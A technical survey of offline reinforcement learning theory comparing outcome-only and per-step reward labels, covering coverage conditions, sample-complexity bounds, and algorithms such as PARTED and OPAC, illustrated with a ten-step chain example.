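# Whether outcome-only reward can replace per-step reward in long-horizon decisions

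## The question, the two kinds of labels and the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the learner, looks for a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total reward over many steps. It has no description of its environment and must work from data. Most of the theory assumes that the data include a reward for every action, but real records are often coarser. A clinic may know whether a patient recovered but not how much each of a dozen treatment decisions contributed. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof as a whole. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, collect such examples and ask how much more data a learner needs when it has one label for a whole attempt instead of one for each step.

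The answer affects how developers of language models spend money on feedback. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) note in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that developers have invested heavily in step-by-step feedback, in which people judge each line of a worked solution, despite the considerable labour. If labels on finished attempts work about as well, developers can avoid much of that labour. If learning from those labels takes astronomically more data, no budget could buy enough of them to make up for the missing detail.

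### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines its finite version by a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon $H$ (the number of steps in one attempt), transition probabilities $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and a reward $r_h(s,a)$ for that action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

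A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$. The return of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the value of the policy is the return it earns on average:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^\star_h(s_h,a_h), \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\,[R(\tau)].$$

The star marks the true reward function. The learner must output a policy $\hat\pi$ whose value is close to that of the best policy, $\pi^\star$. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rewards and lacks only the transition probabilities. The question about labels arises when the learner must also infer the rewards.

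Papers scale rewards differently, which can mislead anyone who compares their theorems. Jia and colleagues scale the return of a whole trajectory to lie between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1, so returns can reach $H$. An error of 0.1 on the first scale is therefore an error of $0.1H$ on the second. Since the data required usually grows with one over the square of the error, changing the scale alone can add or remove a factor of $H^2$ in the amount of data a theorem requires.

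### Step labels and outcome labels

Both kinds of data show every state and every action, and they differ only in what they reveal about reward. With step labels, a record has the form

$$(s_1,a_1,r_1,\;s_2,a_2,r_2,\;\dots,\;s_H,a_H,r_H),$$

and with an outcome label it has the form

$$(s_1,a_1,\;s_2,a_2,\;\dots,\;s_H,a_H,\;R), \qquad R=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h.$$

A chain of ten steps, with one state per step, illustrates the difference. Each state offers two actions, A and B, and both lead to the same next state until the chain ends. The good action adds 0.1 to the return and the other adds nothing, and which one is good may change from step to step. The best policy takes the good action at all ten steps and earns 1. The data come from a policy that chose between A and B by a fair coin flip at every step, so it earned 0.5 on average.

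Suppose one recorded trajectory contains six good actions. With step labels, that single trajectory reveals the good action at every step. A label of 0.1 means the chosen action was good, and a label of 0 means the other one was. With an outcome label, the learner receives only the total, 0.6. This tells it that six of the ten choices were right, but there are 210 ways to pick six steps out of ten. Working out which steps caused an outcome is called credit assignment, and the outcome label leaves all of it to the learner. Further trajectories will rule out some of the 210 possibilities. The dispute is over how many trajectories the learner needs, both in this chain and in much messier problems.

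Real labels are also noisy. Ren and Xie allow the outcome label to be random as long as its average for a given trajectory equals the true return. In a still coarser variant, common in training language models, a person judges which of two finished trajectories is better.

The labels are distinct from the scorers that developers train on them. An outcome reward model is a learned scorer of whole trajectories, and a process reward model is a learned scorer of single steps. Jia and colleagues point out that neither has to be trained on labels of its own kind. A learner can use outcome labels to fit a function that scores steps, by requiring the step scores in each trajectory to add up to its recorded total, and much of the theory depends on this possibility.

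### How much data: polynomial or exponential

Sample complexity is the measure of cost. Chen and colleagues define it as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Here a sample is a trajectory, and the guarantee reads

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure.

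What matters most is how this number grows with the horizon. If it grows like a power of $H$, longer tasks cost more, but the cost can be planned for. If it grows like $2^H$, each further step doubles the bill. In short tasks the two can be indistinguishable, as a comparison with the cube of $H$ makes plain:

| Steps ($H$) | $H^3$ | $2^H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
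| 50 | 125,000 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 100 | 1 million | about $10^{30}$ |

An experiment on ten-step problems could therefore fail to show which regime it was in. Older theory had a similar problem. Jiang and Xie (2025) warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that results about the limit of infinite data hide exponential terms by treating them as constants, however large they are, and that treating everything except $\varepsilon$ as fixed can do the same.

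In this literature, "about as well" usually means "up to a polynomial factor in $H$". That is a generous standard, because at $H = 100$ steps an extra factor of $H^2$ means ten thousand times as many trajectories, which may be acceptable in theory but not in a laboratory. When the factor is exponential in $H$, no realistic amount of data is enough.

### Realizability and coverage

What a learner can get out of fixed data depends on two conditions, one on the hypotheses it considers and one on the behaviour the data contain.

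Realizability is the assumption that the true reward function is among the candidates: $r^\star\in\mathcal{R}$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the learner is willing to entertain. In the chain, a learner that has been told the rules but not the good actions has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ candidates, and the truth is one of them. The size of the set usually enters the bounds only through its logarithm, here about 6.9, so that a large set is affordable. (Learners that estimate future value as well as reward often need more than realizability, and a stronger condition called Bellman completeness, that one step of dynamic programming never leads out of the set of candidate value functions, then comes in.)

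Under this assumption, every candidate in $\mathcal{R}$ is a sum of contributions from individual steps, so what the learner finds out from one trajectory carries over to every other trajectory that shares a step with it. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) also covers the case where the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory. In a ten-step problem of that kind, with two actions per step, the learner can see the label on one of the 1,024 action sequences and still know nothing about the other 1,023.

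Coverage compares the policy that produced the data, the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, with the policy whose value the learner wants to know, the target $\pi$. Let $d^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ be the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $d^{\pi}(\tau)$ the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. State-action coverage and trajectory coverage are the worst-case ratios

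$$C_{sa}(\pi)=\max_{h}\,\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}_h(s,a)}, \qquad C_{traj}(\pi)=\sup_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\pi_b}(\tau)}.$$

Smaller values are better. A value of 1 means the data exactly match the target's own behaviour, and an infinite value means the target does something the data never contain.

If the target in the chain is the best policy, it takes the good action at each step with probability 1. The coin-flipper does so with probability ½, so the ratio at every step is 2 and $C_{sa}=2$. The target always produces the same trajectory, which the coin-flipper produces with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, so $C_{traj}=2^{10}=1{,}024$. Each step added to the chain doubles $C_{traj}$ but leaves $C_{sa}$ at 2. In a thousand trajectories recorded from the coin-flipper, each good action appears about five hundred times, but there is a 38% chance that no trajectory has the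 good action at every step.

$C_{sa}$ cannot exceed $C_{traj}$. The probability of passing through a given state and action is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that do so, and a ratio of two sums cannot be larger than the largest ratio between their matching terms. The chain shows how large the gap can be. Jiang and Xie use a similar example, with a single state that always leads back to itself and two actions chosen at random. They attribute the gap to the Markov property, since exponentially many action sequences all pass through the same state.

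### Why outcome labels look hopeless at first

With step labels, the smaller of the two numbers is usually the relevant one. A learner can fit the reward of each step directly, the fit is good on the states and actions in the data, and transferring it to the target costs a factor of $C_{sa}$. With outcome labels the natural calculation runs differently, and Jia and colleagues set it out before offering their own analysis. The learner chooses the step rewards $\hat r$ whose totals best match the recorded outcomes,

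$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\bigl(r(\tau)-R\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the sum of $r$ along the trajectory. Write $f=\hat r-r^\star$ for the error and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for the value that $\pi$ would have if $\hat r$ were true. The regression keeps $f(\tau)^2$ small on average over trajectories from the behaviour policy. The learner needs it small over trajectories from the target, and the obvious way to pass from one to the other is to reweight whole trajectories:

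$$\bigl|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[f(\tau)^2]}\;\le\;\sqrt{C_{traj}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_b}[f(\tau)^2]}\,.$$

For returns between 0 and 1, the last expectation shrinks roughly as $\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. Keeping the error to at most $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $C_{traj}\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Ignoring constant factors, that is about a million for the chain with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, even though the chain has only 1,024 different trajectories.

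The figure is implausible enough to cast doubt on the calculation, and the inequality shows only that this much data is sufficient, not that less would fail. But the same exponential also appears in importance sampling, a classical way to evaluate one policy from another's data using only outcome labels. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that trajectory, then averages the results. In the chain, this ratio is 1,024 for the one trajectory that agrees with the target policy at all ten steps and zero for the rest, so the estimate ignores nearly all the data. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon.

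Cancellation is the more serious worry. An error at one step can offset an error at another, so the sum is right although its parts are wrong. Zhan and colleagues built a case in which this happens in every record. The equivalent in the chain is data in which the action at step 10 is always the opposite of the action at step 9. The pair then adds 0.1 to every return whether A is good at both steps or B is. No number of outcome labels can distinguish these two cases, even though each action still appears half the time at each step and $C_{sa}$ is still 2. ($C_{traj}$ is infinite, because A-A and B-B never occur.) Zhan and colleagues, who worked with comparisons between pairs of trajectories, concluded that feedback on whole trajectories is intrinsically harder to learn from, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the conclusion.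 Jia and colleagues describe the general view as conventional wisdom.

In that construction, whoever produced the data must remember the action at step 9 to play the opposite at step 10, because the state at step 10 doesn't record it. This behaviour is not a policy as defined above, because a policy's choice depends on the current state alone. The coin-flipper does follow a policy. Its flips are independent, so steps 9 and 10 get the same action in half the trajectories, which breaks up the cancellation.

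### Fixed data and exploration

So far, the data were collected before learning began. This setting, called offline learning, suits problems where experiments are dangerous or slow. Jiang and Xie's examples include clinical trials and education. An offline learner cannot change the dataset's coverage. In the online setting, the learner explores by choosing its own actions and receives labels on the resulting trajectories. In the chain, it could repeat nine actions and change the tenth, so any change in the outcome label would come from that step. But it has to find the informative states itself, and the proofs use coverability instead of coverage. Coverability is the best state-action coverage that any single data distribution could give for all the policies considered.

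### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether the data contain the information is a statistical question: do two reward functions with different optimal policies also produce detectably different labels, and how many trajectories are needed to detect the difference? The answer does not depend on computing time. In the chain with opposite actions at the last two steps, the information is absent, so no algorithm can recover it from the data.

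A practical algorithm may still fail to extract the information. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method whose planning step, they say, is computationally hard in general. Commonly used methods are cruder. In its simplest form, policy-gradient training raises the probability of every action in a trajectory in proportion to the outcome, so a return of 0.6 in the chain makes the four bad actions more likely along with the six good ones. If such training does poorly on outcome labels, the method may be the cause, and the failure would neither follow from a theorem about information nor contradict it.

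The formulas above assume that the outcome label is the sum of the step labels, so that both describe the same objective at different levels of detail. In practice, the two kinds of labels can reflect different objectives. A solution to a mathematics problem may contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, so a person who marks steps will penalise a solution that a person who checks answers rewards. Ren and Xie also study outcomes that combine the step labels by rules other than addition. One is the all-success outcome, which multiplies step marks of 0 or 1 and so equals 1 only if every step is right. A trajectory with nine good actions out of ten earns 0.9 in the additive chain and 0 under the all-success rule.

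## Proofs that outcome labels suffice when the data are fixed

The calculation that gave a requirement of about a million trajectories for the ten-step chain compared the two policies one whole trajectory at a time. Jia and colleagues proved in 2025 that the policies can be compared state by state, even though the labels describe only whole trajectories. Their result assumes that outcomes are exact sums of step rewards, that the behaviour policy chooses actions based only on the current state, and that the set of candidate rewards contains the true one. Under these conditions, the number of trajectories needed depends on $C_{sa}$ and grows only polynomially with the horizon.

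### Fitting step rewards to totals

The method turns outcome labels into substitute step labels. The learner splits its $n$ trajectories into two halves. It uses the first half to compute $\hat r$, the candidate reward function whose sums along the trajectories best fit the recorded totals by least squares. In the second half, it replaces each total with a label $\hat r(s_h,a_h)$ at every step. The learner can then pass the second half to any offline algorithm built for data with step labels.

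Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the error of the first stage. For returns between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bigl|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\bigr|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}\,,$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The bound holds for all policies at once, and each policy pays for its own coverage. Corollary 2 adds the second stage. If the offline algorithm comes within $\varepsilon_{alg}$ of the best policy for the rewards it receives, the final policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

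$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon_{alg}+H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\Pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}\,,$$

with $C_{sa}(\Pi)$ the largest coverage ratio of any policy in the set $\Pi$ from which the algorithm chooses.

In the chain, the regression compares 1,024 candidates, each a guess about which action is good at each step. A candidate with exactly one wrong step gets every total wrong by 0.1, so a single trajectory eliminates it. If a candidate has two wrong steps, its errors cancel whenever the trajectory takes the good action at one of those steps and the bad action at the other. This happens half the time, so each trajectory eliminates such a candidate with probability ½. Adding up the survival probabilities of all the wrong candidates shows that, after eleven trajectories, only the correct candidate remains with probability at least 97%. With step labels, one trajectory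 would be enough. Once the regression has identified the correct candidate, the learner assigns a reward of 0.1 to every good action and 0 to every other action.

The theorem guarantees far less than this. The table below compares the number of trajectories implied by the old calculation and by Theorem 1, for chains of different lengths in which each good action adds $1/H$. Both columns use $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ and ignore constant factors.

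| Steps ($H$) | Old calculation, with $C_{traj}=2^H$ | Theorem 1, with $C_{sa}=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 20 | 1.8 billion | 27 million |
| 50 | about $4\times10^{18}$ | 940 million |
| 100 | about $9\times10^{33}$ | 14 billion |

The new bound in Theorem 1 grows more slowly with the number of steps, but it is still the larger of the two at ten steps and becomes the smaller only at twelve. Both are far above eleven trajectories because they have to hold for the hardest problem with the same horizon, coverage and number of candidates, and the chain is an easy one.

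### Why cancelling errors do little harm

Fitting the totals well is the easy half of the proof. Since the outcomes contain no noise, the true reward fits them perfectly, and a standard argument shows that the average squared error of $\hat r$ on the behaviour policy's trajectories is at most $16\log(2|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n$. The hard half is to carry this over to a different policy without paying $C_{traj}$. The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma does so. For the error $f=\hat r-r^\star$, summed along a trajectory, it states that

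$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\bigl[f(\tau)^2\bigr]\;\lesssim\;H^3\,C_{sa}(\pi)\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_b}\bigl[f(\tau)^2\bigr].$$

Outcome labels can seem unable to suffice because errors can cancel within a trajectory. Suppose some recorded trajectories reach a state $s$ halfway through the task with an accumulated error of $+0.3$ and pick up $-0.3$ afterwards, while others do the reverse. Every trajectory's total is then correct. But a new policy could follow the first kind of trajectory to $s$ and the second kind afterwards, ending with an error of $0.6$, even though the data contain every state it visits and every action it takes.

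A behaviour policy that chooses by the current state cannot produce such records. At $s$ it has no memory of how it got there, so whatever happens after $s$ is independent of whatever happened before. If half the trajectories arrive with $+0.3$ and half with $-0.3$, and the same holds for what they pick up later, then half of all totals through $s$ are off by $0.6$. The dangerous combinations are already in the data, and the regression would have penalized them. In terms of variance, with $\tau_{<h}$ for the part of the trajectory before step $h$ and $\tau_{\ge h}$ for the rest,

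$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(\tau)\mid s\bigr)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(\tau_{<h})\mid s\bigr)+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(\tau_{\ge h})\mid s\bigr).$$

Independence removes the covariance term, the only term that could have been negative. So if the behaviour policy visits $s$ often and the totals are nearly correct, both variances on the right-hand side must be small.

So at a well-visited state the accumulated error on arrival is almost a fixed number. Call it $\phi(s)$. The error still to come must be close to $-\phi(s)$, or else the total would be off on almost every visit. By the same reasoning, when the behaviour policy often moves from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the error of that single step must be close to the difference:

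$$f(s,a)\approx\phi(s')-\phi(s).$$

Some states and moves break these rules, but each makes the totals wrong when it occurs, so they must be rare under the behaviour policy.

Coverage means that the new policy reaches a given state and action at most $C_{sa}$ times as often as the behaviour policy does. The next state then has the same distribution under both policies, so any badly behaved move is at most $C_{sa}$ times as common under the new policy. The probabilities of such moves add over the $H$ steps rather than multiply. In all other trajectories the new policy makes only well-behaved moves, and the errors telescope, so the sum of $\phi(s_{h+1})-\phi(s_h)$ over the trajectory reduces to its two end terms. Both are zero, because no error has accumulated before the first step and none remains after the last.

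The factor $H^3$ comes from two places in this argument. One $H$ comes from adding up the chances of a bad move over the steps. The others come from the approximations. If each of the $H$ steps may deviate from the pattern by a few multiples of $\eta$, the total may be off by up to $5H\eta$, so the proof has to ask for a precision about $H$ times finer on the recorded data than it delivers for the new policy. The intermediate result is

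$$\Pr_{\pi}\bigl(|f(\tau)|\ge\eta\bigr)\;\le\;33\,H\,C_{sa}(\pi)\,\Pr_{\pi_b}\Bigl(|f(\tau)|\ge\tfrac{\eta}{15H}\Bigr).$$

Using squared errors squares the $15H$, so the constant becomes $33\times225=7{,}425$ and the horizon factor becomes $H\cdot H^2=H^3$. The square root of $H^3$ is the $H^{3/2}$ in Theorem 1. Including this constant and the 16 from the regression would multiply the figures in the table by more than 100,000, so they should not be used as a budget.

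The chain gives an idea of how loose the bounds are. A candidate with $k$ wrong steps has an average squared error of $0.01k$ on the coin-flipper's trajectories and $0.01k^2$ on the best policy's, so the ratio is $k$, which is at most 10. The lemma's bound on this ratio is $H^3C_{sa}=2{,}000$ before its constant is included, and the bound from reweighting whole trajectories is 1,024.

Without independence, the proof fails at the variance equation. In the data with opposite actions at steps 9 and 10, the covariance can cancel all the other terms. This condition explains the apparent conflict with earlier work. Zhan and colleagues let recorded trajectories come from any distribution, whereas Jia and colleagues, who extend their bound to comparisons between pairs, assume that both trajectories come from a memoryless policy. The older negative result still holds for arbitrary distributions, but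 it does not rule out a guarantee that needs less data when the policy is memoryless.

### Values are recovered, step rewards are not

Theorem 1 controls each policy's return under $\hat r$, but it does not guarantee that $\hat r$ is right about any single step. No theorem could, because adding $c$ to every reward at step 1 and subtracting $c$ from every reward at step 2 leaves all returns unchanged. No number of outcome labels can therefore distinguish the original reward function from the altered one.

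In the chain, the learner knew that good actions add 0.1 and others add nothing. Suppose instead that it knows only that each action at each step has some fixed reward. It then has twenty unknown rewards, two for each of the ten steps. The totals determine the difference between the two rewards at each step, plus one overall constant, which makes eleven quantities. The totals leave the other nine quantities undetermined, but the learner needs only the ten differences to choose actions in the chain.

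When actions lead to different states, total rewards may not determine even how two actions compare at a single step. Suppose the first action is A or B, and neither gives an immediate reward. A leads to a state with a reward of 0.5, and B leads to a state with a reward of 0.8. Another reward function could give 0.5 immediately for choosing A and nothing in the state that follows, while leaving B's rewards unchanged. The totals would be the same, but A would now have the higher reward at the first step. A planning algorithm that adds the rewards from both steps would still choose B, because its total is 0.8 and A's is 0.5.

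These invisible errors have the form $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ that appeared in the proof of the lemma. They cancel along every trajectory, including those of policies that never produced data, so the learner does not need to detect them. Because of these errors, a developer can use $\hat r$ to choose a policy but not to find which line of a solution contains the mistake.

It also complicates the claim that any offline algorithm will work. The proof of Corollary 2 applies the algorithm's guarantee to the problem with reward $\hat r$ rather than the true reward. Many offline algorithms work with a set of candidate value functions, which predict the total reward still to come. Shifting $c$ from step 2 to step 1 leaves every return unchanged but lowers all predicted values at step 2 by $c$, so a set that is rich enough for the true reward may be too small for $\hat r$. Ren and Xie make the requirement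 explicit by assuming Bellman completeness for every candidate reward in $\mathcal R$, while the corollary leaves it implicit in the assumption that $\varepsilon_{alg}$ is small.

### Which policies the data must cover

Corollary 2 uses $C_{sa}(\Pi)$, so it requires all-policy coverage, meaning that the data must cover every policy the algorithm might return. Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only the best policy, which can be a much weaker condition. For example, the chain could have a third action, C, available only at step 10, that adds nothing and that the coin-flipper never takes. The best policy would not use C, so its coverage would still be 2. The ratio would be infinite for any policy that used C, so $C_{sa}(\Pi)$ would be infinite too.

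The method needs the stronger condition because it fits a single reward function before it chooses a policy. A candidate that gives C a reward of 0.1 fits every record as well as the true reward does. If the regression returns that candidate, an algorithm that maximizes the fitted reward may choose C and lose 0.1. A search over many policies tends to find those whose value the fitted reward overstates, and these are often the policies with the least data.

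Pessimism is the usual remedy in offline learning, and Jia and colleagues adapt it to outcome labels in an appendix. They start from ARMOR, an existing algorithm for data with step labels, which works with complete models of the problem. Each candidate model $M$ specifies both transition probabilities and step rewards. The learner scores a model by the log-probability that it gives to the recorded transitions, minus its squared errors on the recorded totals. It keeps every model whose score comes close enough to the best one, with a margin wide enough that the true model survives with high probability. Among the set $\mathcal M_\alpha$ of survivors, it evaluates each policy under the least favourable model and returns the policy with the highest guaranteed value:

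$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal M_\alpha}J_M(\pi).$$

In the extended chain, C yields 0.1 in some of the surviving models and nothing in others. Its worst case is therefore zero, while the records fix the good action's value at 0.1, so the learner stays with the good action.

A short calculation shows why only the best policy needs coverage. The true model is among the survivors, so the guaranteed value of $\hat\pi$ cannot exceed its true value. And since $\hat\pi$ has the highest guaranteed value, it does at least as well on that measure as $\pi^\star$. Therefore

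$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^\star)-\min_{M}J_M(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^\star)-\min_{M}J_M(\pi^\star).$$

The right-hand side contains only $\pi^\star$. It measures how far a surviving model can underrate the best policy, and the lemma bounds its reward part by way of $C_{sa}(\pi^\star)$. The resulting Theorem 11 has the same form as Theorem 1:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{H^3\,C_{sa}(\pi^\star)\,\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}\,.$$

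In exchange for the weaker coverage condition, the learner needs a set of candidates that contains the true transition probabilities as well as the true rewards. It must also solve a max-min problem like the planning step that Zhan and colleagues call computationally hard. The theorem bounds the number of trajectories needed, not the computing time. Ren and Xie have since obtained single-policy coverage for noisy labels without a model of the transitions, and determined the horizon factor up to logarithmic terms.

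In the worst case, no algorithm can succeed with less than single-policy coverage, with either kind of label. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a proof with a single decision among three actions. The data contain only the first action, which always has reward 0. In one version of the problem, the second action has reward 1 and the third has reward 0. In the other version, these two rewards are swapped. Both versions produce identical data, so an algorithm can't tell which one it faces. Any algorithm chooses at least one of the two unseen actions with probability at most ½, and in the version where that action has reward 1, its expected reward is at least ½ below the best possible.

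### The earlier result of 2022

Three years earlier, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied fixed data with one label per trajectory in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*. They describe their algorithm, PARTED, as the first offline method for this setting with a proof of efficiency in general decision processes. It too fits step rewards to totals by least squares. A second regression works backwards from the last step to predict the value of the state that follows each action. PARTED applies pessimism at each step by subtracting a penalty for the uncertainty in both estimates, then chooses the action with the highest resulting value.

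Their simplest theorem covers linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ entries. The error is of order $dH^3/\sqrt n$, compared with $dH^2/\sqrt n$ for the corresponding algorithm with step labels. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra factor of $H$ to the regression on totals, which has to estimate $dH$ parameters at once. A second theorem covers large two-layer neural networks.

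Both theorems assume what Xu and colleagues call a well-explored dataset. In the linear case, this means that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[\Phi(\tau)\Phi(\tau)^\top]$ exceeds a positive constant, where $\Phi(\tau)$ stacks the features of all $H$ steps into one vector. Equivalently, for every unit vector $v$ of errors in the step rewards, the average of $(v\cdot\Phi(\tau))^2$ exceeds that constant, so every combination of errors changes the total reward of some trajectories.

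The shift from one step to another is exactly such a hidden combination. In a linear problem the probabilities of all possible next states sum to 1, and since each of them is linear in $\phi$, there must be a vector $w$ with $w\cdot\phi(s,a)=1$ for every state and action. Taking $v=(w,-w,0,\dots,0)$ gives

$$v\cdot\Phi(\tau)=1-1=0$$

for every trajectory. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero as soon as the problem has two steps. Read literally, the condition excludes every linear problem with more than one decision, and the theorem for that case has nothing left to apply to. The theorem for neural networks rests on a similar condition on the network's features, to which this calculation does not automatically carry over.

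PARTED attaches a penalty to each fitted step reward, and its analysis works only if those penalties shrink, which requires the individual rewards to be identifiable. Jia and colleagues (2025) do not need this condition because they bound the error in the value of a whole policy, where the shifts cancel. They use the same measure of coverage as analyses with step labels, and their set of candidate rewards can have any form because the bound depends on the set only through the logarithm of its size. The older setting is more general in one respect, because Xu and colleagues allow random rewards, and hence noisy totals, whereas Jia and colleagues assume exact totals.

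### From the theorem to observed gaps

Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels outperform outcome labels in practice, the gap "likely stems from algorithmic limitations" rather than any inherent statistical difficulty. The March 2025 preprint includes two qualifiers, "if any" after the gap and "up to polynomial factors in horizon" after the claim of equal difficulty. The abstract of the conference version omits both.

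Part of this is proved. Even with step labels, some problems require at least about $C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The upper bounds for outcome labels have the same dependence on $C_{sa}$ and $\varepsilon$, multiplied by a power of $H$ and a logarithm. Under the paper's assumptions, using outcome labels instead of step labels therefore cannot raise the worst-case number of samples from polynomial to exponential. On an individual problem, step labels can still require far fewer samples, as in the chain example, where one trajectory was enough with step labels but outcome labels required eleven.

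The paper argues by elimination that if the data contain the information and the learner still fails, the fault must lie in how the learner uses the data. This does not prove that algorithms cause any particular gap, and the paper contains no experiments or analysis of the training runs in which people have observed one. Laboratories compare labels at a fixed budget, where a polynomial factor may explain the whole gap, since $H^3$ is a million at a hundred steps. A gap may also appear because the step labels reward something other than the outcome, in which case better algorithms would not close it.

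The assumptions may also fail, and Jia and colleagues describe one important case when discussing preference training. When a language model's actions are single tokens (words or pieces of words) and its state is all the text so far, the last state contains the entire trajectory. State-action coverage is then essentially the same as trajectory coverage, so replacing $C_{traj}$ with $C_{sa}$ gains nothing.

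## How many more trajectories coarser labels require

The proof by Jia and colleagues leaves open how large the polynomial factor in the horizon has to be. Ren and Xie address this for fixed data, with rewards of up to 1 per step and noisy labels between 0 and $H$. Their algorithm, OPAC, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about

$$n\approx\frac{H^4\,C_{sa}(\pi^\star)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

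trajectories, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that some problems with $C_{sa}=2$ require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, whatever the algorithm. For step labels they cite a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which Xie, Jiang and colleagues proved in 2021, and they put the price of outcome labels at one extra factor of $H$.

The bound of Jia and colleagues seems cheaper, with $H^3$ instead of $H^4$, but it is stated for returns between 0 and 1, where Ren and Xie's error of $\varepsilon$ counts as $\varepsilon/H$. On their scale the requirement becomes

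$$\frac{H^3\,C_{sa}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{(\varepsilon/H)^2}=\frac{H^5\,C_{sa}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

On equal terms, OPAC saves a factor of $H$ and also tolerates noise. The saving comes from a sharper change-of-measure lemma by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), which bounds the average error of the fitted returns instead of the average squared error, with a factor of $H\,C_{sa}$ instead of $H^3C_{sa}$. Bounding the average error is enough because a policy's value is itself an average.

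### How OPAC works

OPAC stands for outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic. The actor is the policy $\pi$. The critic is a function $f_h(s,a)$ that estimates the total reward still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. Three losses tie them to the data. Write $\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}$ for the average over recorded trajectories, $f_h(s,\pi)$ for the critic's average estimate when $\pi$ chooses the action, and $y_h=r_h(s_h,a_h)+f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},\pi)$. Then

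$$\begin{aligned}
L_{1}(\pi,f)&=\sum_h\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\bigl[f_h(s_h,\pi)-f_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr],\\
L_{2}(\pi,r,f)&=\sum_h\Bigl\{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\bigl[(f_h(s_h,a_h)-y_h)^2\bigr]-\min_{g}\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\bigl[(g(s_h,a_h)-y_h)^2\bigr]\Bigr\},\\
L_{3}(r)&=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Bigl[\bigl(Y-\textstyle\sum_h r_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr)^2\Bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

$L_1$ measures how much higher the critic's values are for the policy's actions than for the recorded ones. $L_2$ measures how inconsistent the critic's estimates are from one step to the next, given a candidate reward $r$. Because the next state is random, even a perfect critic would have some error, and subtracting the minimum removes the error that no candidate $g$ could avoid. $L_3$ is the usual loss for fitting step rewards to the outcome labels $Y$.

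Each round begins by choosing the critic and the reward together:

$$(f_k,r_k)=\arg\min_{f,r}\;L_1(\pi_k,f)+\beta L_2(\pi_k,r,f)+\beta L_3(r).$$

Minimizing $L_1$ makes the critic as unfavourable to the current policy as the data allow, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strictly the data constrain the critic. The actor then shifts probability towards the actions that the critic still rates highly, $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{f_k(s,a)/\eta}$, where $\eta$ controls the size of the shift. If the policy gives high probability to an action that never occurs in the records, the critic can give that action a low value without increasing $L_2$ or $L_3$, and the actor then makes it less likely. After $K$ rounds, OPAC returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the $K$ policies at random and follows it for a whole attempt.

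### A chain on which the label is mostly noise

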